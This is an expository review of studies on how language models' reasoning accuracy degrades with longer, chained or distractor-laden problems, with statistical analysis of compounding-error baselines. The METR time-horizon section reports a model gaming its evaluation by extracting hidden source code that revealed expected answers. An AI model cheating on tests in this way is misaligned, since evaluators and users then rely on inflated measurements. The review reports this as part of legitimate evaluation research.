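This still doesn't show why it wrote down the wrong ones. It may have matched the text to a familiar pattern, or it may be bad at percentage discounts and price bands. Testing the added operations on their own could have helped to tell these explanations apart, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not do this.

### Whether a wider spread means pattern matching

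The scores on the 50 sets also spread further apart as clauses are added. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest this is because searching for a matching pattern gets harder. Ivanova and colleagues give the simpler explanation that scores vary more by chance when accuracy is closer to 50%.

If a model solves each of 100 problems independently with probability p, the standard deviation of its score, in percentage points, is

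100 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

The value is 5 points at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 2.2 points on the base problems, 2.4 with one added clause and 3.2 with two. The reported figures are 1.87, 2.59 and 3.43. An estimate from 50 sets is uncertain by about a tenth, so the figures with added clauses are about what chance would produce. The base figure is somewhat low, which would be expected if some problems are much easier for the model than others, because problems it nearly always solves add almost no variation.

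The weakest models provide another test. If the spread reflected how hard it is to find a match, it should keep growing with each added clause, but by the formula it should shrink once accuracy gets close to zero. Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open model from 2023, scored 17.4% with one added clause and 5.5% with two, and its spread fell from 4.82 points to 2.55.

The formula doesn't fit several small models, whose spreads on the longer problems are above 5 points, up to 6.32 for Phi-3.5-mini. A set of 100 independent answers should not produce a spread that wide. Either the answers within a set were not independent or those sets contained fewer than 100 problems. Neither would be a reason to infer pattern matching, so the wider spread adds nothing to the evidence from the drop in accuracy.

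### Training on problems with one added clause

A model that had learned a general method from problems with one added clause should be able to use it on problems with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, generated from 50 templates that did not appear in the test. The model became slightly better at new problems with one added clause and worse at problems with two. Putting solved problems with one added clause into the prompt as examples did not help with two added clauses either. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that more training data is unlikely to improve the reasoning of language models.

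The experiment is too narrow for that conclusion. Ten thousand problems from 50 templates contain only 50 different solutions, each repeated about 200 times with other names and numbers, so the model could do well in training by learning those solutions, without a more general method. The experiment also tested only one small model. The result does agree with Guo and colleagues' finding that training helped with short swapping puzzles but hardly at all with long ones.

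### Chaining whole problems

Adding a clause changes a problem in ways that are hard to measure separately. Joining complete problems avoids much of this difficulty, because researchers can also test each problem alone. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) introduces Compositional GSM, a test made of pairs of GSM8K questions in which the answer to the first supplies a number in the second. The baker problem could continue: "Let X be the number of rolls left. A café buys X rolls and puts 2 in each bag. How many bags does it fill?" A model has to find 18 and then 9, and it gets credit only if both answers are right.

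The expected score is the product of the model's accuracies on the two sets of questions. A model that solves 90% of each should solve 81% of the pairs. This applies the compounding baseline to whole problems instead of steps, which lets the researcher measure the accuracy of each part instead of guessing it from the total.

Most of the 2024 models fell short of the expected score. The shortfall was larger in small, cheap models and in models specialised for mathematics, even though such models can do well on the questions separately. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* attributes the shortfall to distraction by the additional text and poor reasoning on the second question, and rules out leaked test questions as the cause of the large gaps. Further training on GSM8K-style problems could make a model fit that format too closely. A high GSM8K score was therefore a poor predictor of how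 well these models would solve two such problems in a row.

*R-HORIZON* (2025) extends the method to reasoning models, harder problems and longer chains. Its problems come partly from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Chaining the problems doesn't change their numbers. Suppose the answer to problem 1 is 809 and problem 2 involves a walk of 4 hours. The chained version replaces the 4 with the answer to problem 1 minus 805. A model that solves problem 1 can recover the original problem 2 with one subtraction, so larger numbers can't explain a lower score.

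A response counts as correct only if every answer in the chain is right. *R-HORIZON* compares the share of correct responses with the product of the model's success rates on the individual problems. The table uses a simpler baseline, the average accuracy on single problems raised to the power of the number of problems in the chain.

| Model | Test | Single problems | Length of chain | Baseline | Measured |
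|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 24.6% of chains of five AIME 2025 problems, about half the rate expected if it had solved each problem as often as it did alone. To reach that score, it must have solved each problem about 76% of the time on average, so its failure rate per problem roughly doubled, from 13% alone to 24% in a chain. R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, fell much further below its expected rate.

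The two results for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large open reasoning model from 2025, don't fit a general inability to solve several problems in a row. It came within 3 points of the baseline on AIME 2024 but fell nearly 38 points short on AIME 2025, although it solved single problems from both years about equally often. *R-HORIZON* attributes the larger drop to harder problems. The 2025 problems might take more reasoning even when the model gets them right, or the 2024 ones might have been more familiar from its training. Each AIME set also yields only 28 usable problems, and the 30 chains of five use each problem about five times, so a few that the model gets wrong in chains can lower the score considerably.

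### Where the chained solutions go wrong

*R-HORIZON* sorts the failures into four types. In a problem reasoning error, the model gets one of the problems wrong. In a dependency error, it solves the earlier problems but miscalculates the number it should carry forward. In the other two, it stops before answering every problem or reaches its output length limit.

Problem reasoning errors increased rapidly as chains grew longer. Dependency errors also became more common but remained relatively few, so the added subtraction is not the main difficulty. Models often stopped early and so failed to complete the task, but this is weak evidence about whether they could have solved the remaining problems.

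The output limit complicates the comparison with single problems. Most models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response, whether it covered one problem or several, so a chain of five left fewer than 13,000 tokens per problem on average. Models also used more tokens on early problems than on later ones. Part of the shortfall in accuracy may therefore come from the limit or from how the models divided their tokens between problems.

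DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Qwen-32B, a larger relative of the 7B model, did better when the hard problems came first. The compounding baseline is a product, so the order of the problems doesn't change it. *R-HORIZON* suggests that order matters for the models because hard problems receive more tokens when they come early.

Comparing linked with unlinked problems separates two further causes. R1-Qwen-7B fell below the baseline even when the MATH500 problems sharing a prompt were unrelated, and it did considerably worse when each problem required the previous answer. Mistakes carried from one problem to the next can't explain the further drop, because a single mistake already makes the whole chain count as wrong. The link itself must make the later problems harder to solve.

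One published response suggests how added steps can cause errors. A version of R1-Qwen-7B correctly solved the problem whose answer is 809. It then restated the problem about the walk without the 4 hours it should have calculated, and wrote that it could not find the answer without two other quantities. Losing a needed number in this way doesn't fit an arithmetic error or the lack of a method for solving the problem. A single example can't show how common this is.

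*R-HORIZON* also claims that each model has a boundary beyond which its reasoning fails. As chains got longer, the average position of the errors settled at 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for the 7B model and 8,000 to 10,000 for the 32B model. However, a constant error rate would produce a similar pattern without any boundary. If a model has a fixed chance of making an error in every thousand tokens, the average position of its first error approaches a fixed value as chains lengthen. The 32B model's errors could come later just because its error rate is lower.

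In more than half of the problems, R1-Qwen models never went back to check an earlier problem. They did most of their checking within the current problem, so a wrong answer they didn't catch before moving on tended to stay wrong.

In some responses, the final answer was right even though an earlier answer was wrong. This should be almost impossible, because the last problem is missing a number that has to come from the earlier answers. *R-HORIZON* suggests that the models had seen the problems in training. A model that has memorized a competition problem can fill in the missing number or recall the answer. These cases became more common in longer chains. A test that scored only the final answer would have counted them as correct.

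### Training on chains

Training on the same chains gave much better results than the fine-tuning test on GSM8K-style problems. *R-HORIZON* describes several reinforcement learning runs on R1-Qwen-7B, which differ in how many problems each training item links. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 after training.

| Training | Single problems | Chains of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 11.8% |
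| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% |

Training on single problems made the model slightly better at single problems and no better at chains of eight. Training on chains of four raised its accuracy on chains of eight from 11.8% to 50.6%. The compounding baseline for its new single-problem accuracy is about 64%, so most of the shortfall disappeared, even though the test chains were twice as long as any in the training.

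This weakens the claim that further training can't carry over to longer problems, although the two experiments differ in almost every way, including the model, the method and the variety of problems. The chains came from thousands of different problems instead of 50 templates.

It is less clear what the model learned. After the training, it wrote less per problem, divided its tokens more evenly and looked back at earlier problems more often, which are all ways of managing a long task. A model that could already solve the problems but put too much of its effort into the first few would improve in the same way. The near-constant accuracy on single problems suggests that this is what happened, at least on MATH500. On AIME 2024, though, training on chains of two problems also raised single-problem accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 57.9% after training on single problems.

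### When the parts come from one problem

Chains of unrelated competition problems are artificial, and models may fail on them partly because they have rarely seen such texts. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) instead starts from a whole problem and tests the model on intermediate questions taken from it, called milestones. If the model can't solve the whole problem, it gets a roadmap of the solution, either alone or with the milestones' answers.

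In 33% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, the model solved every tested milestone on its own but failed the whole problem even with this help. This was the most common kind of failure for every model. The model needed only the roadmap in 7% to 12% of cases, and both the roadmap and the milestones' answers in 2% to 7%.

The models included Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b, all open models well behind the leading ones of 2026. Their difficulty seems to be putting the parts together. Alternatively, the milestones may not cover everything the solution requires. If the hardest step falls between two milestones, a model can pass every test of the parts, receive all their answers, and still lack that step.

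## Carrying out long procedures

A model that solves every part of a problem but not the whole may not know how to combine the parts, or it may know how but make a mistake along the way. The final score is the same either way, so some researchers give the model the plan and test only whether it can carry it out. Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (doing them). If a model has the plan and every fact it needs but still gets the answer wrong, it has failed at execution.

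### A running total

In their test, the model only has to look up numbers and add them. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the researchers name a word, and the model must add its number to the running total and reply with the new total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −30, the correct replies to those two words are 12 and −18. The researchers therefore give the model both the plan, which is the sequence of words, and the knowledge it needs, which is the dictionary.

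Sinha and colleagues first tried this without a chain of thought, on seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Its average per-step accuracy over those turns was therefore below 95.5%, although the fifteenth addition is hardly harder than the first.

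Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first turn. The task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks, so the extra size seems to make a model more reliable at something it can already do.

### Planting errors in the history

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if its total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share were wrong.

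When all the planted answers were correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 had to come from the longer text. The smaller models got worse, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong planted answers rose. This effect, called self-conditioning, occurred in the largest models too.

For the largest models, the chance of a mistake after a run of correct steps hardly rose over 100 turns, so a constant error rate describes them fairly well on this task. Because self-conditioning begins only after a first error, it can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early in the first experiment.

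Self-conditioning still bears on whether a model understands the procedure. A wrong total at turn 40 doesn't make the addition at turn 41 any harder, so a model that follows the procedure should add the next number just as reliably. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training on next-token prediction, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error. The same tendency lets a model imitate the worked examples in a prompt.

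Asking for a chain of thought did not remove the effect of earlier errors, but with reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. It could also be because the model no longer sees its reasoning from earlier turns, so it works through each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, although hiding all but the most recent turns also helped a Gemma3 model that wasn't using reasoning. Hiding earlier turns works in this task because the next total depends only on the last one.

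Telling models to check their previous totals helped less. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then dropped more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using annotated failures of AI agents, which are models that act over many turns. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures are rough because they come from reading descriptions of what went wrong.

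### Thousands of additions in one response

Another version of the test gives the model all the words at once and asks for the final total. Without a chain of thought, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than about six words. The table shows how many words the leading reasoning models of mid-2025 could add with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the implied error rate per step, assuming that rate is constant.

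| Model | Steps | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A model that adds two thousand numbers correctly has carried out a procedure far longer than any in a school problem. But addition is a relatively easy test, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in small groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with sequences of 2 × 2 matrices to multiply, which is harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without a chain of thought, but reasoning again let models handle much longer sequences. The researchers regard success on such tasks as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

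### Four puzzles and a collapse

Three months before that study, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Several of them had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves required |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
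| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one free space, moving only forwards | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor near another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs, then roughly linear growth |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of N blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly linear growth |

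Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning, mainly by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and attempted every puzzle size 25 times. A program replayed the moves and marked a solution wrong if any move was illegal.

Shojaee and colleagues found three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, models without long reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero, a result the researchers call a collapse. Reasoning moved the collapse to larger puzzles but did not prevent it.

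The reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got larger but, more surprisingly, began to shrink near the point of collapse, even though the models were usually far below their output limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Shojaee and colleagues also checked the candidate solutions inside Claude's reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the correct solution came late, after several wrong ones. On puzzles past the point where accuracy collapsed, Claude found no correct solutions and often stuck to an early wrong one.

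### How much of the collapse is compounding

Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks takes 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.999^1023) of completing them all without a mistake. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares this chance, which falls to 13% with 11 disks and below 2% with 12. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks therefore falls steeply even if the model is equally reliable on every move.

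The published results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this baseline quite well. The model succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with 8 disks, which require 255 moves, implying a per-step accuracy of about 99.3%. With 9 disks, the baseline predicts a success rate of 3%, or less than one success in 25 attempts, and Shojaee and colleagues report a collapse at 9. At the same error rate, half of all runs would go wrong by about move 104, close to where they typically observed the first wrong move with 10 disks, around move 100.

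Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 in the 12-disk puzzle but after move 100 in the 10-disk puzzle. If the error rate were the same for both sizes, the first mistake should come at about the same point. Either each move is harder in the larger puzzle, or the model approaches the two sizes differently.

Shojaee and colleagues argue that random slips are not the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed with greedy decoding. But their test has only one starting position for each size of Tower of Hanoi, so greedy decoding should produce essentially the same answer every time, and we can learn little about the error rate from one failed run per size. A model can also make mistakes without any randomness.

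### Which claims survive the replies

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of his objections is that long solutions don't fit into the output limit. He estimates 10 tokens per move, so 12 disks would take about 41,000 tokens and 13 would take about 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

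The output limit doesn't explain the collapse at 8 or 9 disks, where the list of moves takes at most about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer short. This may happen in some runs, but a model that only stops early leaves a correct, unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves well before the end. Their claim that reasoning models make mistakes on Tower of Hanoi within the output limit still holds.

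Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is partly decisive, because the original test included unsolvable puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a solution exists only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity, so the maximum for a three-person boat is five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the larger puzzles, though they describe the problem as a shift in "puzzle dynamics" rather than a lack of solutions.

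Compounding errors alone can't explain the failures on small River Crossing puzzles. Most models already failed with three pairs, which take 11 moves, and the first wrong move could come as early as move 4. A model with DeepSeek-R1's per-step accuracy on Tower of Hanoi would complete 11 moves 93% of the time, so the individual moves in River Crossing must be much harder.

Lawsen points out that each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while some other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has far fewer possibilities to search than an 8-disk Tower of Hanoi. They suspect that models have seen few River Crossing solutions in training, which would favour the pattern-matching account, but they did not test this.

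Shojaee and colleagues also reported that when they put the solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same sizes. For Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that models already knew the method but failed to carry it out. Lawsen's own test supports this interpretation. He asked several models for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, and nearly all the programs were correct, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The recursive solution is a textbook example, so the models may have remembered it, and writing it down doesn't show that they could follow it for the 32,767 moves that 15 disks require.

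The algorithm in the Checker Jumping prompt searches by trial and error, trying each possible move and going back when it reaches a dead end. It doesn't tell the model which move to make, so a model that followed it faithfully might have to examine many more moves than the solution contains. The collapse on this puzzle therefore doesn't show that models fail when they only have to execute prescribed steps.

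Researchers have not settled why the reasoning gets shorter. If a model gives up on writing out a thousand moves, as Lawsen suggests, reasoning less is a sensible response to a tedious task and is only weak evidence about the model's ability. However, this explanation is less convincing for puzzles with short solutions, and the same pattern appeared in most of the experiments. The observation holds for these models from early 2025, but it does not establish a fundamental limit on reasoning.

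### Steps that fail every time

A fairer test of execution gives the model a strategy that determines what to do next. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) did this for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The instructions for Checker Jumping explain how to recognise unsolvable positions, and any legal move that avoids them is correct. The model had to write out the board after every move, which shows whether it chose a wrong move or recorded a correct one wrongly.

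They compared three ways of organising the work. The model could write the whole solution in one response, make any number of moves and then start again from the current position, or make one move per prompt, seeing only the current board. The last method generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on some larger puzzles. Forgetting earlier moves does no harm here, since the board contains everything the model needs.

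Prompting for one move at a time has a drawback, though. If the model records the board wrongly, the next prompt starts from the wrong board, and nothing reveals the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this a no-recovery bottleneck. How much it matters depends on how the errors are spread across steps. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong no more than 8% of the time on any step. In Checker Jumping, it was almost perfect on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps.

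Voting can fix the first kind of error but not the second. Suppose the model answers the same step repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead, and all its wrong answers agree. If its error rate is q, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

q³ / (q³ + (1 − q)³)

The chance that the vote picks the wrong answer is about 1 in 1,500 when q = 0.08. When q = 0.6, it is 77%, so voting makes the step less reliable in that case. Meyerson and colleagues used a similar voting scheme in 2025 to carry out a million steps of Tower of Hanoi without an error, as Pushkin and Abbé note, but the same approach gets stuck on Checker Jumping.

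Their remedy, called LEAD, first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current board and from the one before. LEAD discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the current move by vote. The table shows how often each approach solved the whole puzzle.

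| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | Single moves | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of its attempts at the 288-move puzzle and none of its attempts at the 255-move puzzle. Length alone cannot explain this difference. The shorter puzzle must contain at least one step that the model nearly always gets wrong, even with voting.

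On its hardest steps, o4-mini typically left out one red checker when it copied a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 added a blue one. Both models usually identified the right move despite these simple copying errors. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, as the disks in Tower of Hanoi are, to prevent such mistakes, but they did not test this. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone does not explain which steps are hard.

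In the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2's success on its hardest step depended on where its response began. It succeeded half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The board and the rules were the same in each case, so the starting point should not have mattered. The model could clearly do the step, and its failures were closer to a habit of miscounting certain rows than to a missing procedure or a random slip.

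LEAD gets around such weaknesses but uses far more tokens. For the 195-move puzzle, o4-mini wrote about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 460,000 for single moves without voting. An external program also tracked the board and controlled when to query the model again. The results therefore show how reliable a model can become with outside organisation, but they don't show how long it can carry on by itself.

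All these experiments give the model the plan. When a model has to find its own route, an early wrong choice can do more damage than a later mistake. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested this on questions that require following a chain of links through a database. Their main model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, chose whichever link looked most promising at each step. It often chose a wrong link at the start and rarely recovered. When the researchers forced a correct first choice, this method did as well as one that looked ahead. The result doesn't apply directly to reasoning models, because they might look ahead in their chain of thought, which this step-by-step method doesn't allow.

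### Time horizons

Real tasks don't come with a count of required steps, so METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also reports the task length for an 80% success rate.

If a model failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. The measured ratio is much lower. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's figures for GPT-5. METR published both horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same original set of tasks.

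| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Claude Opus 4.5 did better on long tasks than its record on shorter ones would suggest. It succeeded on 80% of 27-minute tasks. If it failed at a constant rate per minute, its success rate would fall to 50% at about 84 minutes, but it didn't fall that far until 289 minutes. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. It may almost always fail some short tasks and almost always complete some long ones. Agents can also notice an error when their code doesn't run and then fix it, so one error is less likely to ruin a long task than a long list of moves.

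The 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon barely changed. A model can therefore become capable of much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, although two models are not enough to establish a trend.

Later figures are larger and much less certain. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, to its chart at no less than 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

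Cheating is a further difficulty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

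Even a precise horizon would apply only to a particular kind of task. Lee notes that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much human work depends on other people and on changing goals. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than in those extrapolations.

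## Adding an irrelevant sentence to a school maths problem

An irrelevant sentence, such as one about somebody's shoe size, adds no required steps to a problem, so if adding it lowers accuracy, a longer calculation can't be the cause. In 2023, Shi and colleagues ran the first systematic test of such sentences in school maths problems, using the GSM-IC dataset.

### Building the variants

Shi and colleagues started from 100 easy problems in the GSM8K training set. Each had been solved by at least one of their prompting methods, and 60 need only two steps. In one problem, Jeanne wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. She has 5 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each problem, just before the question. They built the sentence from a template with blanks for a person and a number, and varied three of the sentence's features.

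| Feature | Close to the problem | Far from the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | [Person] rides [number] kilometres to the bus station every day | The shoe size of [person] is [number] |
| Person | Jeanne's father, Jeanne's neighbour | Ada, Jack |
| Number | 5, 6, 7 | 1,000, 5,000 |

A number counts as "in range" if some number in the problem or its solution is at most ten times larger or smaller. Each problem has 8 templates, 10 people and 8 numbers, which would make 64,000 variants across all the problems. The actual total is 58,052, probably because some templates lack one of the blanks.

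The researchers checked by hand that each added sentence was acceptable English and did not change the answer. One problem asks how many cherry saplings "she" has left. After they added a sentence about Kim's mother, "she" could have meant Kim or her mother, so they changed it to "Kim". They were less strict about plausibility. In their main example, the added sentence implies that Claire's father was 14 when she was born.

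### Average accuracy and consistency

Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2022, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on a random sample of 4,000 variants, about 40 for each base problem. They report micro accuracy, the share of all variants that a model solves, and macro accuracy, the share of base problems for which it solves every variant in the sample.

The table gives the results for code-davinci-002. In least-to-most prompting, the model breaks the problem into simpler questions, then answers them in order.

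| Method | Original problems | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one example | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Least-to-most, one example | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Python program, one example | 83% | 54.4% | 5% |
| "Let's think step by step", no example | 44% | 29.0% | 1% |

The two scores differ so much because one wrong answer among about 40 variants makes the whole base problem count as failed. Macro accuracy works like the compounding baseline, with variants in place of steps. A model that solved each variant 98% of the time would solve all 40 versions of a problem only 45% of the time. A model can therefore have a low macro score even if distractors rarely mislead it, and the score would fall further with more variants per problem.

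The mistakes are also spread very unevenly across problems. If least-to-most prompting had an independent 77.5% chance of solving each variant, it would get 40 in a row right about once in 27,000 tries. It did so on 18 of the 100 problems. Irrelevant sentences must rarely cause mistakes on some problems and cause them much more often than average on others.

In summarising the macro scores, Shi and colleagues write that no more than 18% of the problems a method could originally solve stayed solved under every distractor. The 18% is actually a share of all 100 base problems. Least-to-most prompting had originally solved 94 of them, so the 18 that stayed solved are 19% of the problems it could solve.

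### Twenty attempts at each variant

Those scores come from greedy decoding, with one answer per variant. Shi and colleagues also randomly sampled 20 answers to each variant. With either chain-of-thought or least-to-most prompting, at least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the variants.

So code-davinci-002 could almost always produce the correct answer with the distractor in place, and a missing procedure probably doesn't explain its failures. But one success in 20 is a weak test, because a model that is right only a quarter of the time also has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of being right at least once in 20 independent attempts. The model could solve the problems but not reliably, which matters to someone who asks once and doesn't know the answer. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults,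 so perfect reliability would be too strict a standard for understanding.

The 20 answers also help to distinguish random errors from consistent ones. If the errors are random, a majority vote among the answers, a method called self-consistency, should usually give the right one. Voting raised micro accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1% for chain-of-thought prompting and from 77.5% to 93.4% for least-to-most. Many of the original errors were therefore random and went away when the model answered again.

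With chain-of-thought prompting, the right answer was among the 20 sampled answers but lost the vote in nearly 12% of the variants, so a wrong answer must have come up at least as often as the right one. On the original problems, voting failed only 4% of the time. The distractors seem to have produced many repeated errors, as the pattern-matching account predicts. In one published example, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, while her mother's monthly rent is $10. Lucy has $76 left, but the chain-of-thought, least-to-most and program solutions all subtracted the rent and gave $66.

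### Whether the number is what distracts

Shi and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about which irrelevant sentences lower accuracy most. In their introduction, they write that changing the number makes no notable difference but that overlap in wording with the original problem matters. Later they report that sentences with in-range numbers are generally harder. Their detailed results resolve this. The table shows how many points of micro accuracy each model lost when a feature of the added sentence was close to the problem instead of far from it.

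| Model and method | Topic | Person | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 17.6 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 12.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| code-davinci-002, program | 19.4 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 9.6 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Problems with in-range numbers were harder in every row, but usually by so little that the difference could be chance. With roughly 2,000 variants on each side, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 3 points. So the statement about the direction of the effect and the one about its size are both correct. The topic had by far the largest effect. Overlapping names had a clear effect in only two of the five rows.

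An irrelevant sentence about a shoe size lowered accuracy much less than one about the distance to the bus station, which suggests that the models did not simply put every number they found into the calculation. Using irrelevant numbers in the thousands did not help the models much, although a pupil could easily dismiss such numbers in a problem about fairground tickets. The models seem to have responded more to what the sentence was about than to the number in it.

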